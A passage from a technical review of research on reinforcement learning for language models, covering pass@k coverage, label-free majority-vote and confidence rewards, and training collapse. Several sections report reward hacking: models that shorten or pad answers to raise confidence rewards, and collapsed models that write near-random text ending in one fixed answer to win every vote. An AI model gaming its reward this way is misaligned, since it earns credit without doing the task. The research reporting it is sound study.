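Whether a question belongs to this set depends partly on luck. Suppose a researcher tests the same model twice on a question that it gets right in 1 of 1,000 tries, with 1,024 tries per test. There is a 23% chance that the correct answer turns up only in the second test. If the researcher had trained the model in between, the question would look newly solved even if training had changed nothing. There is also a 23% chance of the reverse, which would look like a loss. With 8,192 tries per test, each chance falls to about 0.03%.

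Failing to find the answer also sets only an upper limit on the model's success rate. Wu and colleagues calculate that 8,192 tries without a success give 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 2,700. A rate of 1 in 1,000 is therefore unlikely, but the rate could still be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion.

Drawing more samples doesn't remove the formatting problem. When Wu and colleagues tested a base model on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, they had to clarify the prompts and convert answers such as "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" to "3 × 11 × 17", the form the grader required.

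### Any answer with nonzero probability

The most generous standard counts every answer that the model has any chance of giving. To get its next-token probabilities, a language model computes a score z(v) for each token v in its vocabulary and applies the *softmax* function:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σᵤ exp(z(u)).

The softmax exponentiates finite numbers, so it gives every token a positive probability. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so every response has a positive probability too. If giving an answer positive probability counted as knowing it, the model would already know the correct answer to every question, along with every wrong answer, and no training, including pretraining, could create knowledge.

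(Programs that sample from a model often discard its least likely tokens, which does reduce some probabilities to zero. But a user can change that setting without changing the model.)

Wu and colleagues show how much the probabilities of responses can change while the set of possible responses stays the same. With a verified reward, a full update multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 72 billion at the KL weight used in *DeepSeekMath*. A vote multiplies the odds of the winning answer by the same factor. This would raise an answer's probability from one in a billion to 98.6%, but under the nonzero standard, that answer would still count as something the model already knew.

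In practice, training on that question alone wouldn't get there, because it can reward only the responses it samples. With 64 rollouts per visit to the question, an even chance of sampling the correct answer takes about 11 visits if the answer's probability is one in a thousand, and about 11 million if it is one in a billion. Even then, a majority vote would almost always penalize a single correct rollout. The number of samples needed is therefore a practical limit on what training can reinforce directly, as well as a measure of what a model knows.

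### Anything the model could work out

Training on other questions can get around this limit. Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right half the time, independently of the other steps. It will solve a ten-step problem in 1 of 1,024 rollouts and a thirty-step problem in about 1 of 1.07 billion. These are almost exactly the two cases above, although the model is equally good at the individual steps in both. If practice on other problems raised its accuracy to 95% per step, it would solve the ten-step problem 60% of the time and the thirty-step problem 21% of the time.

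One could say that the model already knew how to solve the thirty-step problem because it could do every step, or that it had learned to solve a problem that was previously out of reach. Wu and colleagues suggest that training may also have made some puzzles in their tests newly solvable by making existing skills more reliable in combination, but they did not test this.

The main argument for calling such answers old knowledge is the data-processing inequality, which Huang and colleagues also invoke. Let W be the truth about some matter, let X be the model's parameters together with the training questions, and let Y be anything that a procedure produces from X without further contact with W. Then

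I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The rollouts, the votes and the retrained parameters are all examples of Y. Self-training can therefore never increase the total information about W.

This argument settles the question for facts that nobody could deduce, such as which company made a particular bus. But the number of divisors of 60 follows from the rules of arithmetic. An ideal reasoner would have no uncertainty about it, so the mutual information is zero both before and after training. The inequality still holds, but it is irrelevant to whether a real model can produce the answer. Most experiments on label-free training use mathematics, where the information argument is least useful.

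Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the difficulty to an assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Mathematicians derive new theorems from long-known axioms. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. By the usual measures, neither process creates a meaningful amount of information, because a short description of the starting point already determines the result. But a reasoner with limited time can use a proved theorem or a trained chess program in ways it can't use the axioms or the rules.

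To capture this difference, Finzi and colleagues consider every program P that can assign probabilities to some data X within a time limit T. They choose the program P* that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to describe the data with the program's help. The length of P* is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that an observer with that much time can learn. The second term, evaluated for P*, is the part that still looks random to that observer. Unlike ordinary information, both quantities can increase when a fixed procedure transforms the data.

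They demonstrated this with cellular automata, which are simple rules that repeatedly update a row of on-or-off cells. They trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 updates. Under one rule, the models learned the pattern almost immediately. Under another, they made no progress because they couldn't distinguish the result from random noise. Under a third, they kept improving as they were given more computing, which indicates high epiplexity. The three rules are about equally simple and take the same amount of computing to run, so computation produces structure worth learning only in some cases.

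This reply shows that a model could gain usable knowledge without outside information, but not that voting or confidence rewards would provide it. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, whether or not the structure helps with a particular task, and the structure in a model's outputs can include its systematic mistakes. AlphaZero also had a reliable signal, because the rules of chess determine who won each game, whereas a majority vote includes no check on whether the winning answer is correct.

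Defining what a model already knows as everything it could work out is also too generous. By this definition, a student who has learned the standard axioms of mathematics already knows every theorem anyone will ever prove from them.

### Knowledge in the activations

A model may also hold information that hardly affects its answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) measures knowledge by pairing correct answers to a question with wrong ones and counting how often a score ranks the correct one higher. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a *probe*, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an answer).

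Across three models and about 1,700 factual questions, the probes' scores were on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best scores based on outputs. In one example, Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, had to name the maker of the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and it never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 tries. The probe still ranked both correct answers above all four wrong candidates. On about 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it.

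A correct answer that appears in 1 of a billion rollouts could therefore be known in this sense, while one that appears in 1 of 1,000 might be a lucky guess. But a probe can only rank answers it is given, so it tests whether the model can recognize a correct answer, which is easier than producing one. Gekhman and colleagues also trained their probes on labelled answers to other questions, so the method still needed some correct answers.

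### The standards behind the three positions

Researchers who hold that training only surfaces existing knowledge use more than one standard for what the model already knew. The theorem of He and colleagues concerns the model's most likely answer. But when training corrected two of the model's answers, they explained this by noting that its most confident rollout out of eight had usually been right. That explanation treats an answer found within a few samples as already known. Huang and colleagues start from the information argument, under which anything the model could work out was already there. They treat the difficulty of reaching an answer as a separate question and measure it by the number of samples needed.

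On the opposing side, Wilson and colleagues count a change in the majority answer on held-out problems as evidence of new learning. They attribute such changes to information from other problems, carried through the shared parameters, and don't claim that training created information from nothing. The 13 majority answers that went from wrong to right in their test can therefore count as new knowledge if the standard is the model's most likely answer, but not under the information argument. Both sides could accept this and still disagree about how often such corrections happen and what their limits are.

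Researchers who attribute the gains to format or memory use a version of the sampling standard that favors the base model. They count an answer as already known if the model can produce it with a better prompt, get credit for it from a more lenient grader, or recall it from pretraining.

We can say that a model already knew an answer if it gave that answer within a stated number of samples before the reinforcement learning. Under this definition, training could either elicit knowledge or create it, and other researchers with the same model can check which happened if they know the prompt, the sampling settings and the grader. If we instead counted every answer with nonzero probability as known, training could never create knowledge. Counting only the most likely answer would make creation common, and counting everything the model could work out would leave almost nothing in mathematics to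 create. Researchers could also test for knowledge with a probe, but the result would depend on how they trained the probe.

Whether the model already knew an answer that starts at 1 in 1,000 rollouts still depends on how many samples researchers choose to draw. But if training raised an answer's frequency from 1 in a billion rollouts to 1 in 2, that would count as creating knowledge even with the 16,384 samples that Wu and colleagues drew in their largest tests.

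## What pass@k shows when the rewards are correct

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an answer key decides every reward. This training usually makes a model more accurate on a single try, but several studies have found that it reduces the model's coverage, meaning the number of questions it can solve within hundreds of tries. Correct rewards do not always reduce coverage, however, and rewards that the model computes for itself can have the opposite effect on a rare correct answer. Both points weaken the argument that label-free training must reduce coverage because training with correct rewards does.

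### Where the curves cross

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after training with verified rewards. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six mathematics test sets, from grade-school problems to AIME. They also tested two programming models and one that answers questions about images. They drew up to 1,024 samples per question on the smaller test sets and usually 128 on the larger ones.

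The trained models did better on a single try. As k increased, the base models improved faster and caught up after tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead by k = 128.

The models solved mostly the same problems before and after training. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems before training and 19 afterwards, and all 19 were among the original 23. On a stretch of about 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a related model solved 23 before training and 20 afterwards, losing four and gaining one.

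The loss also grew as training went on. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from a collection called Omni-MATH, and kept another 821 for testing:

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
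| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Over the whole run, the number of test problems the model could solve within k tries fell by about 43, out of 821. Most of the drop came after step 150, when single-try accuracy on the test problems had almost stopped rising.

Training with correct rewards can make a model worse at problems it rarely solves. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 of 200 tries, which gives it a pass@256 of 72%. Yue and colleagues drew eight rollouts per problem during training, and eight rollouts would include a correct one only about 4% of the time. Otherwise, all eight rewards are zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update, while the updates for other problems keep changing the model. If those changes cut the success rate to 1 in 2,000, pass@256 falls to 12%.

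The trained model's pass@k is lower than the base model's partly because its answers are less varied. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, measured by entropy. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

Early in training, the effect is small enough to depend on the algorithm. In a comparison of six algorithms (the GRPO run had trained for 150 steps), three ended with a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on the Omni-MATH test problems, and all six did on MATH-500. The paper's statement that base models consistently outperform trained ones at large k is therefore too strong, but its longer runs do show a clear loss on hard problems.

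### Questions gained and lost

An average can hide changes in which questions a model solves. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu and colleagues compared results question by question, using the measure of empirical support described earlier. They drew between 1,024 and 16,384 samples per question for most models, and 256 for OLMo 2.

| Trained model | Gained | Lost | Solved before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
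| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 36 | 163 | 2,400 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 48 | 175 | 2,388 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 28 | 56 | 2,715 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 26 | 86 | 2,685 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 8 | 23 | 2,418 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 16 | 23 | 2,474 |
| OLMo 2 1B (mathematics only) | 83 | 104 | 761 |
| OVR 7B (mathematics with images) | 3 | 4 | 781 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some of these changes are due to chance, but if training had left all the success rates unchanged, gains and losses would be equally likely. A split of 48 gains to 175 losses would then be almost impossible, but the splits in the last three rows could easily be chance. The larger models also lost very little. The second version of ProRL lost about 7% of the questions that its starting model could solve, and the two 14-billion-parameter models lost about 1%.

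The gains are real too, and most are outside mathematics. Only 9 of the 48 questions gained by the second version of ProRL are in mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle from Reasoning Gym, the first version stayed ahead of its starting model at every number of samples tried. On others, it was ahead only when the number of samples was small. In one graph-coloring task, it solved 96% of the puzzles on a single try, up from 12% before training, but both models solved all of them within 2,048 tries. In a task about counting legs, it improved from 4% to 28% on a single try, but within 1,024 tries it solved only 30%, compared with 40% for its starting model.

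### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Lucky guesses can greatly inflate pass@k on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guesses at random has about a 64% chance of getting any given problem right within 1,024 tries.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter measure called CoT-pass@k. It uses the same formula as pass@k, but counts a response as correct only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer, are correct.

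Suppose 16 of 1,024 responses reach the right answer, but only one of those 16 uses sound reasoning. Pass@128 is then 0.88, while CoT-pass@128 is 0.125.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The base model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@k and in places overtook it, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-pass@k for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on AIME 2025, which appeared too late to be in the base model's training data. The stricter measure made little difference on MATH-500 and AMC, because the base model could already solve most problems properly within a few tries. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

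Nobody could check that many solutions by hand, so Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model judge the reasoning. They ran it several times on each response, tried different rules for combining its verdicts, and checked some of the hardest cases themselves. The judge had to reject incomplete as well as wrong reasoning, so it may have rejected some base-model solutions that were correct but brief.

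Hand checks by Yue and colleagues suggest that guessing only partly explains the base model's correct answers. They removed the AIME 2024 problems that Qwen2.5-7B could sometimes answer without writing any reasoning, which left 18. Then they read every correct response to the problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its tries. The base model solved seven such problems and had at least one sound solution for five of them, with a sixth unclear. The trained model solved six and had at least one sound solution for four. On GSM8K, the base model had a sound solution for 24 of its 25 hardest solved problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pass@k curves also cross on programming problems, where a guess would have to pass a whole set of tests.

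Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward that checks only the final answer should improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that a response with sound reasoning earns the reward, β the chance that a response with unsound reasoning does, and p the share of responses that are sound. In a large group, the expected advantage of a sound response is

(1 − p)(α − β) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α is greater than β, which is normally true if an answer key decides the rewards. The result is about the questions a model trains on, and it does not guarantee any improvement on others.

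### Whether longer training helps

Training might also stop too soon for a model to discover anything. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, suggests that earlier experiments may have trained in a single domain, often mathematics, and ended before real exploration could begin. ProRL trains for much longer on a wider range of tasks. It keeps the KL penalty but periodically resets the reference model, so that the penalty does not hold the model close to its starting point.

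ProRL is therefore the most important row in the table of gains and losses, and it shows the largest net loss. Four of ProRL's developers also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash?*, so hostility to the method does not explain the result. ProRL extended what its starting model could do on a few kinds of puzzle, but across all the tests it lost more than three questions for each one it gained.

Wu and colleagues also followed a DAPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps, drawing 256 samples per question at each checkpoint. On OlympiadBench, a set of 675 competition problems, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 by step 30, and had gained 5 and lost 61 by step 300. Coverage on AIME 2025 rose from 21 problems to 22 and then fell to 20, too small a change to mean much. On the larger tests, coverage showed no sign of recovering as training continued.

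Longer training can still improve reasoning on a single try. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) graded a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model both with and without regard to the format of its answers. Early training mostly taught the model to format its answers correctly. When they restarted the run from an apparent plateau and trained for another 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

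### Tasks with room to improve

A model can gain coverage only on questions it doesn't already cover. Du and colleagues identified 29 GSM8K problems that a Qwen model got wrong before training, using greedy decoding, and right afterwards. They then sampled the base model 64 times on each. It solved all 29 at least once:

| k | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass@k | 0.235 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

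This is a clear example of elicitation, but the base model already solved these problems in almost one try out of four, on average. A test of grade-school problems cannot show whether training would help with problems that the model almost never solves.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled difficulty by generating their own arithmetic word problems and training models on them from scratch. They measured difficulty by the number of operations a solution needs. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on problems needing 2 to 10 operations, then trained them with GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses could not inflate pass@k.

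On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range of problems it trained on. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both on that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model hardly ever solved. The paper calls the 11-to-14 range the model's "edge of competence". The model has nothing to gain from problems that are too easy and produces no correct rollouts to reward on ones that are too hard.

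In a related experiment, the pretraining data included a second type of story, with different characters and settings, but only in its simplest problems. When these problems made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning could not transfer the models' skills to the new setting. When they made up 1%, it could, even for problems with 20 operations. Reinforcement learning with correct rewards therefore needs some relevant pretraining data, but a small amount can be enough for large gains.

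This study helps explain the conflicting results. Most of the tests that Yue and colleagues used resemble material common in pretraining data, whereas the puzzles on which ProRL stayed ahead do not. But the models in the study were tiny and were trained only on arithmetic stories, so the exact boundaries may not apply to ordinary language models.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, argue that the fine-tuning done before reinforcement learning causes the loss of coverage. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 rose too. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly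 lowered pass@32. They suggest that fine-tuning had already shown the model the solutions, so reinforcement learning could do little more than sharpen what the model had learned.

This may explain some of the losses of ProRL, which began from a model already trained on another model's solutions. It can't explain the mathematics results of Yue and colleagues, who studied models trained directly from the base version. The tests also stopped at k = 32, and Yue and colleagues often found that base models caught up only at larger k. Part of the early gain may come from better formatting, since the reward included a bonus for correct format. Some runs on early checkpoints also failed and are not in the figures.

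The clearest increase in coverage comes from a method that also trains on a stronger model's solutions. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sample a model 256 times on each training problem to find the ones it rarely or never solves. They fine-tune it on the stronger model's solutions to a few of these problems, apply GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty, and repeat the process twice. Each round uses 20 to 43 of the stronger model's solutions.

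Across five models and three mathematics tests, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points. The effect of ordinary GRPO varied widely, however. It cut the pass@256 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%, but raised that of Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%.

Cai and colleagues count 538 cases in which a base model failed to solve a problem within 256 tries. Their method solved 226 of these, and their totals imply that it failed on 38 problems the base model had solved. The 226 may be too high, because they count 86 initially unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while the pass@256 scores imply 53. Even so, the method gained more problems than it lost, the reverse of the result in *The Invisible Leash?*. But they compared only the base model, ordinary GRPO and the full method, so their results do not show how much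 of the gain came from the stronger model's solutions. Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on solutions, without reinforcement learning, kept or raised its coverage on all six tests. DAPO reduced the same model's coverage on four of them.

### A few decisions that change the answer

A higher single-try score does not have to mean lower coverage. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, then generated responses using both the base and trained models. At each position, their program compares the two models' most likely tokens. If they differ, it uses the trained model's token; otherwise, it samples from the base model as usual.

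The program used the trained model's choice of token at only about 4% of positions, yet this raised the base model's single-try accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making the base model begin each response with "Alright", as the trained model tends to, produced about a third of the gain alone. The rest depended on the trained model's later choices. When the program instead used the base model's own most likely token where the two models disagreed, accuracy reached only 14.7%.

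| Number of tries | Base model | Trained model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 19.3% | 18.4% |
| 16 | 30.0% | 40.0% | 43.3% |

With 256 tries, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. A mix of whole responses from the two models, in proportions that gave the same single-try accuracy, solved about 61%. The combination seems to have kept useful variety that training had removed from the rest of the response.

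The same study weakens some of the evidence for pure sharpening. Karan and Du had found that sampling from the power distribution almost matched GRPO on MATH-500. But in this study, which limited responses to 8,192 tokens, power sampling scored roughly 8 to 12 points below the trained models on MATH-500 and brought no consistent gain on AIME. Sharpening the base model's distribution did not lead it to the tokens that mattered most on hard problems. Producing those tokens need not require new knowledge, though, because the base model may already rank them second, and ordinary sampling would sometimes select them.

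### From correct rewards to self-made ones

Together, these experiments, all on models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, support a qualified version of the argument's first half. Long training with correct rewards tends to reduce coverage on tasks the model already covers well, but it can increase coverage on tasks the model solves only occasionally. The implications for label-free training depend on what happens to correct answers that the model seldom gives.

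Suppose one of eight rollouts is correct, five share the same wrong answer, and the other two give different wrong answers. Cai and colleagues work out the advantages for rewards of 0 and 1. If m of G rollouts earn the reward, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of √((G − m)/m) and each of the others −√(m/(G − m)). Applying this to both kinds of reward gives:

| Rollout | Advantage with verified reward | Advantage with majority vote |
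|---|---|---|
| Correct (1 rollout) | +2.65 | −1.29 |
| Leading wrong answer (5 rollouts) | −0.38 | +0.77 |
| Other wrong answers (2 rollouts) | −0.38 | −1.29 |

A verified reward reinforces a correct answer most strongly when that answer is rare. If only one of 64 rollouts were correct, its advantage would be +7.9 with a verified reward but negative with a majority vote. The expected advantage of sound reasoning also becomes negative when a wrong answer wins the vote. Sound reasoning then rarely earns the reward, so α is smaller than β and training favors unsound reasoning on that question.

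Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend training on problems that a model fails on one try but can solve with many tries. A wrong answer is most likely to win the vote on these same problems, so majority voting loses much of what lets correct rewards increase coverage. Voting can still work on some of them if the wrong answers vary enough for the correct one to get the most votes, but on the SynLogic puzzles it produced almost none of the improvement that correct rewards did.

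Confidence rewards need a separate argument, because nothing in their formulas favors or penalizes an answer for being rare.

Majority voting is likely to cause similar losses of coverage. Most of the test problems were not in the training data, so updates on other problems must have caused the losses on them. Wilson and colleagues found that majority-vote updates and verified updates point in nearly the same direction on average. This is the best evidence that voting can replace an answer key, but it also suggests that early training with majority votes has much the same side effects as training with correct answers. In their runs, the two rewards led to similar pass@64 after 10 steps.

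Self-made rewards don't necessarily narrow coverage, because the loss depends on how far training moves a model as well as on whether the rewards are correct. Training with correct rewards for 450 steps reduced Qwen2.5-7B's coverage by about 43 test problems. Rewards so noisy that their updates cancelled out would leave coverage unchanged. A short run with majority-vote rewards could therefore keep more coverage than a long run with rewards from an answer key. Mild sharpening can also raise pass@k when k is small or moderate.

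The comparison with correct rewards supports the narrower conclusion that when majority voting picks a wrong answer to a question, any improvement on that question has to come from training on other questions.

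## What happens to accuracy and coverage as self-rewarded training goes on

In most long runs, accuracy rises for a while and then falls, sometimes to zero, instead of continuing to climb or levelling off. If label-free training taught a model new things, accuracy could keep climbing as the gains built on one another, because, as Zuo and colleagues suggest, a better model produces better votes to train on. If training only makes better use of what a model already has, accuracy should level off once the model's single answers agree with its votes.

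### The rise and the fall

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, once using majority votes for the reward and once using correct answers. On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, the model trained on votes at first matched or beat the model trained on correct answers. Later the vote-trained model's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, a pattern called *collapse*.

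The training settings mainly affected when the model collapsed. Splitting each batch of 64 questions into single-question updates caused collapse within 20 steps, because most updates then used rewards that an older version of the model had earned. Using more rollouts per question also sped up collapse. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass through the data. When He and colleagues combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

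A larger model and a different algorithm gave a similar result. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on three sets of problems and tested it on recent competitions. When trained on MATH or on older AIME problems, the model reached about the same peak accuracy as when it was rewarded for matching the correct answers. On DAPO-17k, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of what training with correct answers eventually achieved, and then dropped. The model had seen roughly half of the questions once by then. Accuracy also dropped when training on MATH continued for more than two passes.

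Shafayat and colleagues also tested, in effect directly, whether gains compound. They had the base model vote once on every question and kept those labels for the whole run. If the model's votes got much better as it improved, labels updated during training should have worked better. The fixed labels gave about the same accuracy and a more stable run. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) later compared the two kinds of label across six tests. Fixed labels scored slightly higher, with 43.1% against 42.2% for Qwen3-4B-Base and 32.8% against 30.6% for OctoThinker-8B, a Llama model with extra mathematical training.

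Training can still collapse when the labels are fixed. When He and colleagues fixed both the votes and the rollouts for 1,024 questions, accuracy on other problems fell to zero. Their model kept training on the same responses, whereas Shafayat and colleagues' model generated new ones at every step.

### How different rewards fail

He and colleagues compared five rewards on the same 1.7-billion-parameter model, tuning the settings for each. They found three patterns of failure.

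One reward was the probability of the whole response, and the model trained on it learned to write very short answers. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, so longer responses tend to score lower. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003.

A model can increase two rewards, negative entropy and the average log-probability of the sampled tokens, by repeating itself. Both are averaged over the response, so adding predictable tokens raises them. If a response has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, its average log-probability is −0.69. Adding 100 repeated tokens with a probability of 0.99 raises the average to −0.35 without improving the answer.

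**Slow decline.** Majority voting and self-certainty held up best, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. Self-certainty was stable at every number of rollouts tried, but it improved the model little.

Models can also exploit majority-vote rewards. After the collapse on DAPO-17k, Shafayat and colleagues' model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This earns the full reward because every rollout agrees with the vote. The model that Rahman and colleagues saw writing 0 in every answer box exploited the reward in the same way.

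The theorem on repeated voting does not predict this outcome. Under the theorem, each question settles on its own initial majority answer, which would leave accuracy close to that of the base model's majority vote. A habit has to spread between questions through the shared parameters for a model to give one answer to every question. Wilson and colleagues use the same kind of spread to explain how voting corrects wrong majorities, but useless habits can evidently spread this way too.

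### Few questions and many questions

The number of different questions strongly affects whether training collapses. He et al. trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on subsets of DAPO-17k with between 32 and 16,384 questions, for 600 steps each. Runs with 32 or 128 questions were stable, but runs with 512 or more collapsed. Repeating the smaller runs with different random seeds gave the same result.

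Their explanation is that training on a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 questions, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057, and with 512 questions it was about twice that. Shafayat and colleagues, who saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, attribute this to the reward. Once all the rollouts for a question agree, that question no longer affects training, so a model trained on 30 questions soon has nothing left to learn from. When there are thousands of questions, new ones keep producing disagreement, which the model can easily remove by giving the same answer to every question.

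The two explanations can both be true, but the second makes stability less impressive, since it means that a run on a small set keeps its gains because the model has stopped learning. Much of the best evidence that trained models can beat the base model's majority vote comes from runs like this, on a few dozen test questions. Those gains can be real and lasting, but they give no reason to expect more from further training.

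### How long a model lasts

He et al. propose using collapse as a measuring tool. They define a model's *collapse step* as the training step at which fewer than 1% of its majority-vote rewards match the rewards an answer key would give. Matches become this rare only when nearly all the rollouts agree on wrong answers, because a wrong response that differs from a wrong majority answer gets a 0, just as it would from the answer key.

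Across seven Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, those that collapsed later in self-rewarded training gained more on AIME 2024 when trained with correct answers. The step at which a model collapsed predicted these gains better than the difference between its pass@256 and pass@1 did. Measuring that step required no answer key and less than a fifth of the tokens needed for full training runs.

If this correlation holds up, it supports the surfacing view, because the same starting condition would limit both kinds of training. He and colleagues take that condition to be how well a model's confidence tracks correctness. The evidence is thin. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, three of the models lasted 14 to 22 steps and the other four lasted 112 to 195, so the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between two groups of models. The gains were also measured on a test that some Qwen models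 have partly memorized. In both pairs that He and colleagues compared, the smaller model outlasted the larger one, which would be odd if the collapse step measured how much a model knows. Qwen3-1.7B lasted longer than Qwen3-4B, and the 3-billion-parameter OctoThinker lasted about 40 steps longer than the 8-billion-parameter one.

One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, did not collapse during its run. It is a small Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 reasoning samples. More than 80% of its majority-vote rewards were correct throughout the run, while the share for the ordinary Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to nearly zero by step 200.

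### Confidence rewards on programming problems

The same distilled model did collapse when trained on programming with confidence as the reward. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained it on 6,753 programming problems. They tried self-certainty, negative entropy, the average log-probability of the sampled tokens, and *probability disparity*, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each position. They left out majority voting because two correct programs can look different, so a vote would need a way to tell that they do the same thing.

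On LiveCodeBench, training with negative entropy peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps, compared with 15.4% for verified rewards by step 100. None of the confidence rewards kept improving the model, and self-certainty had lowered its score to 9.3% by step 200. Responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to about 1,000 or fewer, although in some runs they grew until they reached the 8,192-token limit. The first responses were already close to that limit, so part of the early gain may have come from more responses finishing within it.

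The rewards also became less informative as training went on. Jin and colleagues found that after 105 steps, training on self-certainty had raised the model's confidence in both correct and incorrect programs, and the gap between them was smaller than in the model trained with verified rewards. A confidence reward helps only while the model is more confident in correct responses than in wrong ones, so it becomes less useful as this gap narrows.

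In a second set of runs with a longer response limit, the distilled model scored 15.2% with random rewards, 14.5% with the best confidence reward, and 18.5% with verified rewards. There is no sign that this model learned anything about programming from confidence rewards that random rewards would not have brought out.

Qwen3-4B is a clear exception to the claim that confidence rewards always fade quickly. With self-certainty as the reward, it reached 41.5% on problems from August 2024 to February 2025, compared with 34.6% with verified rewards, and it kept this lead until the run ended at step 105. On problems from the following three months, the two rewards gave nearly equal results, 26.3% and 26.5%. The lead could be missing on the newer problems for several reasons, including that the model recalled older ones. The run was also shorter than the most stable mathematics run, which lasted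 1,000 steps.

### Coverage under self-made rewards

Rising accuracy can hide a loss of coverage, as in the earlier three-answer example. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* looks for this loss in real models. It compares majority voting with EVOL-RL, a method that also rewards variety. The table shows Qwen3-4B-Base before and after training on two sets of questions:

| Training questions | Method | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@16 |
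|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Base model | 10.0% | 32.4% | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| MATH | Majority vote | 12.1% | 23.2% | 6.8% | 28.6% |
| MATH | EVOL-RL | 20.7% | 47.6% | 17.5% | 39.9% |
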